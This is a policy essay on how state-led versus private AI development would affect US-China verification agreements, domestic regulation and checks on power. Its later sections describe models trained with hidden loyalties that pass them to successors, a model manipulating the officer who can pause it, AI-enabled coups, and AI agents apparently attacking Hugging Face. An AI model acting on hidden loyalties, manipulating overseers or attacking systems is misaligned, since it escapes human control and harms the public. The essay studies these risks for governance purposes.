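| **Many uses** | Possible with limited inspections or none (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, modern drones, anti-satellite weapons) |

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because intelligence services could recognise heavy armour and large guns. Nuclear technology is harder to police, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States still accepted inspectors because a visitor to a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military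 objection. They also saw inspections as a useful way to show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. The signs of military use would be hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings. States would refuse, because that access would also reveal methods used in many other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail for these reasons, even if the rivals are equally strong and want a deal.

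Their theory fits the historical record well, but they classified the technologies themselves, presumably knowing which ones had become subject to agreements. They also accept that politics and the balance of power matter. They therefore go further than the evidence supports when they call the difficulties with AI "insurmountable".

### Applying the theory to private and state-run labs

The following is an inference from Vaynman and Volpe's theory, which doesn't compare private and state-run AI. Today's commercial AI industry closely fits their dead zone. A software company and an intelligence agency can use the same model, as reports about Mythos suggest. A large cloud data centre may serve thousands of customers, and an inspector could learn something about many of them.

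A state-run project could be easier or harder to inspect. If a government moved all frontier training to a few dedicated sites with civilian staff and kept military systems elsewhere, inspectors could visit without seeing much of the economy or the armed forces. Training would still be hard to interpret, but it would be isolated, like uranium enrichment, which states have allowed inspectors to examine.

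If the defence ministry ran the same sites and used them to prepare cyber operations, every inspection would risk exposing military secrets. The project would stay in the dead zone, and its owner would have even more reason to keep inspectors out. The Pentagon-led project that Congress was asked to study in June 2026 would be closer to this second kind.

Isolation would help only with training, because a model in use would spread through the armed forces and the economy just as a private lab's model does. An agreement about training is therefore more likely to succeed than one about use.

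A limit on every large training run, military or civilian, would also mean that inspectors didn't have to tell the two apart. They would only have to distinguish large training runs from other computing. That is also difficult, but it is a technical problem, and the history of arms control doesn't show that it can't be solved.

### Fewer teams but more hostility

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows why merging a country's labs may not be enough to make AI development safer, even though it would reduce the number of competitors.

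In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its caution, and the fastest team builds the first powerful AI. The winner's caution is the probability that its AI is safe. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity", so for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is no better than a disaster.

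Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader chooses caution *s*. The runner-up can accept defeat and expect *s* × (1 − enmity). Or it can cut its own caution to just below *s* minus the leader's head start, win, and expect about that much. It will accept defeat only if:

*s* ≤ head start ÷ enmity

With a head start of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader sets its caution at 0.4, the highest level it can safely choose, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

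More teams make a close second place more likely. If capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average head start is a third with two teams but only a sixth with five. The average chance of disaster is then:

| Teams | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 42% | 67% |
| Five | 67% | 83% |

Two fully hostile teams are about as dangerous as five moderately hostile ones, although this estimate uses invented inputs, so the exact percentages mean little. If the United States and China each merged their labs, and the mergers made them much more hostile to each other, the gain from having fewer teams could disappear. But a merger might also lengthen the leader's head start by pooling compute, which would allow more caution.

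Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model. If two fully hostile teams know nothing about either side's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50%, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. This is a problem for supporters of inspections, since an inspection might show a country that it is behind. But teams in the model cannot sign agreements, and the main purpose of inspections is to enforce them, so the result is a better argument against sharing information without agreed limits than against inspections in general.

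### How a national project could provoke a rival

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China would race harder or attack before the American project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and that even winning could endanger democracy at home.

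The situation between rival states has been described as a trust dilemma, in which both governments would rather hold back together than race, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

Some invented scores show why verification matters so much in a trust dilemma. Give each government 10 if both hold back and 3 if both race. A government that races alone gets 7, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is the better choice when:

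10*p* > 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or *p* > 50%

Inspections can raise *p* above that level without changing what either side wants.

One objection is that some leaders would score racing alone above 10. A president who expected to control superintelligence and win permanently would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests a similar view. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the dangers of war and of losing control of superintelligence make victory worth much less than it seems. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether leaders believe in those dangers as firmly as they believe in the benefits of winning.

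*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that rival states will sabotage each other's AI projects. A state that saw a competitor getting close to AI dominance could hack its training runs or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper calls the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", because the threat of sabotage would keep states from seeking dominance. It opposes a Manhattan Project for AI partly because China would notice such a large effort and respond. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November 2026 about the danger of losing control of superintelligence.

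Peter Wildeford objected in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that governments can't see each other's progress clearly enough for the threat of sabotage to work as a deterrent. A country might attack too early because of a false alarm, or fail to notice a real breakthrough. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay if the victim had copies of its work elsewhere.

It is also unclear how much a national project would add to the danger. A private data centre is no harder to bomb than a public one, and a rival that expects superintelligence to decide a war will fear it whoever owns the lab. State ownership would mainly remove doubt about the government's intentions. It might make an attack less likely, because attacking a government site is closer to an act of war, but it could also make retaliation more violent.

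Some of the provocation has already happened under private ownership. The Cairo Review argues that as American labs make stronger claims about the dangers of frontier AI, they strengthen the case for keeping it from China and give China more reason to treat the labs as part of an American security project. American officials have encouraged that view. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026).

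RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight hypothetical scenarios, sorted by how centralised AGI development is and which countries gain from it. It concludes that centralisation has a large effect on the geopolitical result. If only a few governments control AGI, an agreement among them could cover nearly all of it, though each would have a great deal to lose if another cheated. If many companies and groups have AGI, a deal between two governments would cover only part of the danger.

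### What inspectors could see in earlier agreements

**The Baruch Plan.** In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for nuclear control to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly developing its own bomb, wanted the American weapons destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed.

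The US government controlled its entire nuclear programme, so it could offer to put all of it under international management without persuading any companies. But this control didn't solve the problem of who would disarm first. A state-led AI project that was ahead would face the same problem, because its rival would have to accept inspectors while the leader still had its best models.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks civil nuclear material in most countries. The five states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers must not help others get nuclear weapons, but they don't have to open their own arsenals to inspection. They voluntarily let the agency into some civil plants, but inspectors still have the least access in the countries with the most dangerous programmes.

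If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, the United States and China might open their commercial data centres to inspection and exempt their military ones. Moving frontier training from private labs to the Pentagon could therefore exempt the most important work from inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that governments can open private factories to foreign inspectors. Armed forces make little use of chemical weapons, but civilian industry uses chemicals widely. Vaynman and Volpe note that companies therefore pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. During some visits, the treaty lets a country restrict what inspectors see by covering equipment, putting away papers and logging off computers.

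That compromise works for a chemical plant, where inspectors can take samples, but it would be nearly useless at a data centre, where they would need to check the computers themselves. The convention is still the best precedent for private labs, because it combines an international treaty with domestic laws that bind companies. It also lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, although none did in its first 25 years.

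The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of this work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop medicines and vaccines. The treaty had no inspections. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence.

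This case is strong evidence against the view that state control makes promises more reliable. The Soviet government could have ordered all these laboratories to close, but it used its control to hide them. A state that runs its own AI labs could more easily keep an agreement or secretly break one.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

All four precedents concern weapons, and two are nuclear. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, on subjects including early development, security strategy, international agreements and domestic safety rules. It acknowledges that critics often point to differences between the two fields, but argues that the comparison can still inform policy.

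Gibbons thinks nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy astray. She says analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of them: who has command, how safety works, and the image of a Manhattan Project. She finds the comparison of command partly useful, because an American president can order a nuclear strike alone and the head of a frontier lab can also make a decision that affects millions of people. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, and a launch kills directly, whereas a model causes harm later, when people misuse it.

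A state-led project would replace several chief executives with one president. A rival would have a single person to negotiate with, but that person could also abandon the deal alone. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch a nuclear first strike, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. A state-led AI project could adopt a similar rule, such as requiring several officials to approve any training run above an agreed limit.

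Another difference is where a treaty can set a limit. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even an old, simple bomb changes how others treat it. The value of AI increases gradually, so negotiators would have to choose a limit on compute or capability. They would then have to lower any compute limit as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given capability.

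AI capability increases gradually, which might make agreement easier because governments could tolerate imperfect inspections. A model slightly above the limit may not give its owner much of an advantage, whereas a single hidden nuclear bomb is a serious violation. Imperfect inspections would no longer be tolerable near the point where AI starts to improve itself rapidly, if such a point exists, because a small lead could soon become a large one.

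### Counting chips

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, lists ways to check on AI development, including satellite images, energy monitoring and inspections of chip factories. Four of the main methods are chip counts, site inspections, workload monitoring and whistleblowers.

Chips are the natural place to start, because few factories can make the best ones. Countries could register each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and report where it goes. The difficulty is how few chips a cheat would need. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed does about 8 × 10^14 operations a second. For a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations, roughly the size that the largest runs reached in 2025, a developer would need:

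10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^14 × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 14,500 chips

A chip register that was 99.9% complete could miss 20,000 of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for such a training run. Those 20,000 would draw around 20 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres. The chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone, estimated at over 100,000, would be more than enough for the run.

But a run of that size would no longer be at the frontier, and reaching a limit ten times higher would require 145,000 hidden chips. Counting chips is therefore better at preventing a secret project from taking the lead than at preventing secret projects altogether.

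Private ownership makes it easier for outsiders to count chips, because companies publish accounts and suppliers report sales, but governments can buy chips through classified contracts. A state-led project has the advantage of a single owner, which can declare all its chips at once if it chooses to be honest. According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, Trump said in November that he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, although he had not yet discussed it with his advisers. Such a ban would make it easier for Washington to count American companies' chips and would leave fewer of them in third countries, where neither side controls the site.

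### Inspecting sites and workloads

Satellites can find a large data centre from its size, power lines and cooling equipment, but can't show what its chips are doing. American officials had the same problem with nuclear plants. One wrote in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a plant, but that it was usually impossible to learn what went on inside without an inspection (Vaynman and Volpe).

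Inspectors could confirm on site that the registered chips were present, check how they were connected, and look for unreported equipment. A treaty could limit what else they learned by restricting where they went or how long inspections continued. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, for example, ended inspections after a set period.

To learn whether the chips were training a forbidden model, inspectors would also have to monitor the work. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

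1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors take a sample of chips and check that the fingerprints match a declared, permitted training run.
4. Separate checks on chip sales make it hard to build up a stock of unmonitored chips.

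Sampling makes this practical. Suppose a forbidden run uses 1% of the chips in a very large fleet. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the run is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The method depends on trustworthy chips, but the country under inspection holds them for years and might tamper with them or feed them false records. Inspectors also need to verify a training run without taking a copy of the model, which would be the kind of espionage governments fear. Separate monitoring devices built jointly by both sides might help, but they would take time to develop and test.

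### People who might speak up

Staff may notice a secret project that satellites cannot detect. An employee of a private lab can resign, talk to a journalist and usually find another job. More than a thousand frontier lab employees showed they were willing to criticise their industry in public when they signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI down.

Employees with security clearances risk prison if they reveal classified work, and a secret project would divide information so that few of them understood the whole. Someone may still talk, as Pasechnik did, but he came forward about 15 years after the Soviet Union had expanded its programme. A treaty could require both countries to protect people who report violations to inspectors, but that protection would be much more credible at a private lab.

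| Check | Private labs | State-led project |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Accounts and sales records help outsiders | One owner can declare everything, or hide classified purchases |
| Site inspections | Possible under domestic law, with limits for trade secrets | Possible at civilian sites, unlikely at military ones |
| Workload monitoring | Mixed commercial work is hard to sort | Simpler at a site that only trains models |
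| Whistleblowers | Staff can leave and speak publicly | Secrecy laws discourage them |

No country has yet accepted such checks on AI, so these comparisons are inferences. They suggest that a civilian state project could be about as easy to verify as private labs, and in some ways easier. A military project would do worst on nearly every check.

Private labs in the United States are also adopting some domestic checks that a treaty could build on. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January. China would have little reason to trust auditors whom American companies choose and pay, but labs that already keep records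 for auditors would have less work preparing for treaty inspections.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about inspections or limits on training. According to The Cairo Review, they were already considering a dialogue, mainly because of Mythos, when Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May 2026. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested that the United States could use its lead to set up an international system for safer AI that might include China.

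China and the United States held their first official AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the time, Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China called it the AI dialogue. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is trivial, but it shows that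 each side will describe even a simple agreement in its own way.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning.

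A channel for rival governments to tell each other about AI incidents will work only if each government knows about incidents in its own country. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. American labs still have no general federal duty to report such cases. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington might have had nothing useful to tell Beijing for days. A government running its own lab might find out sooner, but it would have to admit its own mistake to a rival. Mandatory reporting by private labs would give a government the information without that conflict of interest.

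### The understanding reached in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred at one point to "any military decisions" but at others to "major" operations, a limit that would exclude many decisions.

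VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

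The Shenzhen understanding is close to what Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies in the dead zone. They suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, so that each side only has to observe what the other does. But a violation then becomes visible only after the damage. With the Shenzhen understanding, an outsider may also be unable to tell, even after an attack, whether a person approved it. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

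Both armed forces also have a reason to interpret the rule loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. If people take minutes to decide and a machine takes seconds, commanders under attack may approve whatever the machine recommends.

Who owns the labs makes little difference to this rule, since states already control their armies. It would matter much more for a limit on AI training, which the US and Chinese governments have not publicly discussed. Under such a limit, the US government would have to bind several companies, while the Chinese government could rely on the powers it already has over Chinese labs.

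Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Beijing was ready to respond to further restrictions with its own. One thought Trump was less able to keep his promises after losing the midterm elections, and another said China sees him as restraining people in Washington who are more hostile to it. An understanding that depends so much on one president might not last beyond his presidency.

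Trump said after the trip that he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24, but he gave no details. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Even agreeing on what counts as a serious incident and a major military action would be progress, because inspectors can't check compliance with a rule until both sides know what it covers.

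## How state leadership would affect regulation and checks on power

If the United States agreed with China to limit AI training, it would also have to enforce that limit at home. As long as frontier labs are private companies, the government sets the limit and a separate developer must obey it, and either can take the other to court. If the government became the developer, another body would need the power to block a training run or a release.

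Nobody in the United States clearly has that power over private labs today, since even the order on Fable 5 covered only foreign access. State leadership would therefore remove fewer existing checks than one might expect. It would have more effect on checks that Congress might create in 2027, because laws written for companies often don't apply to a government lab.

### Whether current AI laws would bind a government lab

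The European Union's AI Act can cover a state developer, since its definition of a provider includes public authorities. But Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds or uses them. It also excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, so most of the Act's duties begin at release. A European government that trained a frontier model only for its intelligence services would probably have no obligations under the Act.

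A state lab would find it harder to stay exempt if its model also had civilian uses. *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage, states that the Act covers systems with both military and civilian purposes, as well as military systems later used for civilian work or policing. A state lab that also offered its model to hospitals would therefore have to comply. An army, however, can adopt a regulated civilian model without the Act applying to the military use. According to a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, national security is difficult to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing, and a future court ruling might narrow the exemption.

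California's SB 53 covers any "person" who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

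Two definitions would let a federal lab avoid much of this. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also counts a developer as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and a lab funded entirely by Congress might have no revenue. If a company like Anthropic ran the lab under contract, its revenue would count, but the company could still redact published documents to protect national security.

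SB 53 is mild even towards companies. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls it "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The law lets the attorney general seek penalties from a lab, but gives no official the power to stop a training run.

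New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). In March 2026 the governor signed an amended version that closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026) and has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of compute. The old test would have been more likely to cover a state lab with vast computing power but no revenue.

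### Why US states have little power over federal work

Even without these exclusions, a US state could do little to regulate a federal lab. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and under a line of Supreme Court decisions going back to 1819, states may not tax or regulate federal operations unless Congress clearly allows it. This limit would also apply to Illinois's frontier AI law, whatever its definitions say about federal activity.

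Federal contractors have less protection from state law than the federal government itself. A state can usually apply its ordinary laws to them, provided it doesn't single out federal work or try to control it. In 2018 Washington State made it easier for people cleaning up the former Hanford plutonium plant to claim compensation for illness. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in 2022 because it treated federal contractors worse than other employers. A state law that singled out labs working for the federal government would probably fail for the same reason.

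The Trump administration has also opposed some state regulation of private labs. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an executive order that suggests several ways to challenge state AI laws, including through the Federal Trade Commission.

Federal regulators would also struggle to control a federal lab. The Federal Trade Commission investigates companies, not other agencies, and the Commerce Department's testing centre relies on labs to volunteer their models. If two agencies disagreed about whether a model was safe, the president could side with the lab.

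People harmed by a state lab would find it harder to sue. The federal government can be sued only where it has consented, and the main law giving that consent excludes policy judgements by officials. A state lab would therefore have little reason to join a scheme like Dean Ball's, in which private overseers offer labs protection from some lawsuits.

Some laws bind governments but not companies. Constitutional limits on searches and censorship apply to the state. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under freedom of information law, but a private lab can refuse such a request without giving a reason.

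### What classification hides

Secrecy would weaken many of these protections. Freedom of information law exempts properly classified records, and the government can ask a court to keep secrets out of a lawsuit. The leading case arose from the 1948 crash of an American B-29 bomber. The widows of three civilians on board sued, and the air force refused to hand over its accident report, claiming that it would expose secret equipment. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the claim without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, contained very little about the equipment and dealt at length with poor maintenance.

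Journalists can publish what they learn, but their sources risk prison. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. The government had relied on a law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret even if a private citizen works it out from public sources, and there is no equivalent law for AI.

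Outside researchers would lose the most, because they currently find many faults in commercial models simply by using them, and they could not do that with a model that only cleared officials could use.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already let one agency build, promote and regulate a dangerous technology. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan Project's work in 1947 and made the country's nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own nuclear power stations and told the AEC to encourage the new industry and keep it safe.

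The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's own safety advisers reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it would be safe there. The AEC approved construction anyway and withheld the report from the public. Congress responded by requiring the AEC to publish such reports and hold hearings. In 1966, part of the reactor's fuel melted, although almost no radiation escaped.

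A more damaging dispute came in the early 1970s. Small-scale tests in Idaho raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. At long public hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own specialists testified that they doubted the AEC's safety standards. By then many people, including some supporters of nuclear power, no longer trusted the AEC's assurances.

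Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian reactor licensing in January 1975, while reactor research and weapons production went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The NRC could therefore refuse a licence without setting back a programme of its own. A presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, still found some of the old promotional spirit at the NRC. Critics now more often accuse the NRC of being too slow. Regulators have a reason to be slow, because they get blamed for accidents but not for reactors that nobody builds.

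After the split, the Energy Department and its predecessor still set and enforced most nuclear safety rules for their own plants, so the weapons sites did not gain an outside regulator. In 1986, under public pressure, the department published about 19,000 pages of records on Hanford. They showed that the site had released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the 1940s, some of it deliberately during a secret experiment in 1949, without the knowledge of people living downwind, who did not find out for almost 40 years.

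Outside checks on the weapons sites came slowly and in pieces:

- In 1984 a federal court ruled that hazardous waste law applied to a weapons plant in Tennessee.
- In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Energy Department must let the board in and answer its recommendations, but can reject them.
- In 1989 the FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, and the contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.
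- In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past pollution at a uranium plant. Congress changed the law that year to let states impose fines for hazardous waste.

People who lived near the AEC's bomb tests in Nevada did worse in court. In 1984 a judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn them about fallout and awarded damages in ten cases. An appeals court overturned the decision in 1987 because how to conduct the tests was a policy judgement. Congress set up a compensation fund in 1990, nearly four decades after the tests began.

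The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a good precedent for the conflict of interest, which would be stronger if the government ran a lab than if it only held shares in one. It is a less exact precedent for the harm, since reactors stay in one place and radiation can be measured. The AEC's weapons sites may be a closer comparison than reactors, because a national AI project would probably be secret too.

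### What a state could do better

A state that owns the lab can order safety measures directly, without having to define a frontier model in law, wait for a company to break a rule and then win a lawsuit. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that a sole developer could also set a single threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful competitor would overtake it. Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, lets the company lower its safeguards if such a competitor overtakes it.

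A government office can both run and regulate a technology well, as the US Navy's nuclear reactors show. The office that has run them since the late 1940s also regulates them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license them. The Navy says they have never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for over 30 years, insisted on very strict standards and personally interviewed officers who wanted to join. But the programme had two advantages that an AI project would lack at the start. Its technology was well understood, and its own crews lived beside the reactors.

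A state would also have no customers to win or investors to satisfy, though fear of a foreign rival can replace commercial pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed some of the project's haste on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress. They went ahead with the first bomb test despite a small perceived risk of igniting the atmosphere.

Finally, officials could share intelligence about spies and planned attacks with everyone in the project who needed it. They can already share it with cleared employees of private labs, but clearances are slow, and Anthropic waited 18 months for its own.

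### Seven safeguards and who would enforce them

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. The paper proposes seven "safety features", based partly on interviews with specialists, for a project under direct government control.

1. **Information escalation.** Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go straight to the president through a system like the one the intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could also dispute a decision anonymously before a panel. The leaders would enforce the reporting themselves, so whistleblowers would be the main protection if they didn't want to hear bad news. Congress might have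 to extend the law to protect people who used the new channel.

2. **Pause protocols.** Any technical employee could halt a training run by contacting a designated officer, whom the project would keep away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. The project would also stop at set points, such as before training and before internal use, until its staff had made a convincing case that it was safe to continue. A board would have the final say.

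3. **Board oversight.** This board would consist of civilian technical experts and could forbid a training run at a new level of compute. Congress would have to give it that power by law. It would be stronger than the board that oversees nuclear weapons sites, whose advice the Energy Department can reject.

4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team would check whether the project followed its own rules, and a separate one would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage. A special inspector general could lead the audits and report to Congress, but could not stop a training run. In the Pentagon, the defence secretary can even block an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must be told.

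5. **A geopolitics division.** Analysts would track China's progress and plan for crises such as a stolen model, a threat of war or an attempted coup inside the project. They would work separately from the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Only the executive branch and a few members of Congress would be likely to see their work.

6. **A verification project.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance with an AI treaty, perhaps with other countries. Congress could insist on this by funding it separately. If it succeeded, foreign inspectors could help enforce limits on the main project.

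7. **A plan for automated research.** The project would limit how much authority AI systems could have and how far they could speed up its work. A 30-fold acceleration might need 30 times as many hours of human review. The board would approve the plan and its limits.

The second, third and seventh safeguards all rely on the board, so its independence matters more than any other detail. Hastings-Woodhouse uses the NRC as one model for appointing its members. But in June 2025 Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said he had received no reason. That year the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. A president who wanted a training run to go ahead might be able to replace a board that blocked it.

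The paper also accepts that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for models far more capable than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. The board would then face strong pressure to weaken the rule.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a few people seize a country. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. AI systems that could fight, gather intelligence and run government offices would make such refusals less important.

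The paper identifies three dangers:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a lab could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and eventually to military systems.
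- **Exclusive access.** A small group with the only copy of a much more capable model could use it to plan a takeover or develop new weapons before anyone else could respond.

A national project could combine all three, since the same president would command the army and control the best AI. This is one reason Davidson and Hadshar lean against a single project. Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, searching models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities. A state could adopt all of these, but the person they are meant to restrain might also be in charge of carrying them out.

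Supporters of state leadership can reply that private labs also concentrate power, and with less accountability. Voters don't elect a lab's chief executive, and no outsider currently has a legal right to inspect a lab's models for secret loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include the leaders of AI companies among the people who might attempt a coup.

The reply is strongest for secret loyalties, which a company might be able to hide from a government that didn't inspect its models. It is weaker for an open seizure of power, because a company has no army and the state could cut off its electricity or arrest its managers. Public inspection of private labs would reduce the danger of secret loyalties without giving the president control of the model. It would need inspectors who didn't simply answer to the president, a difficulty the board would also face.

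### Which checks would remain

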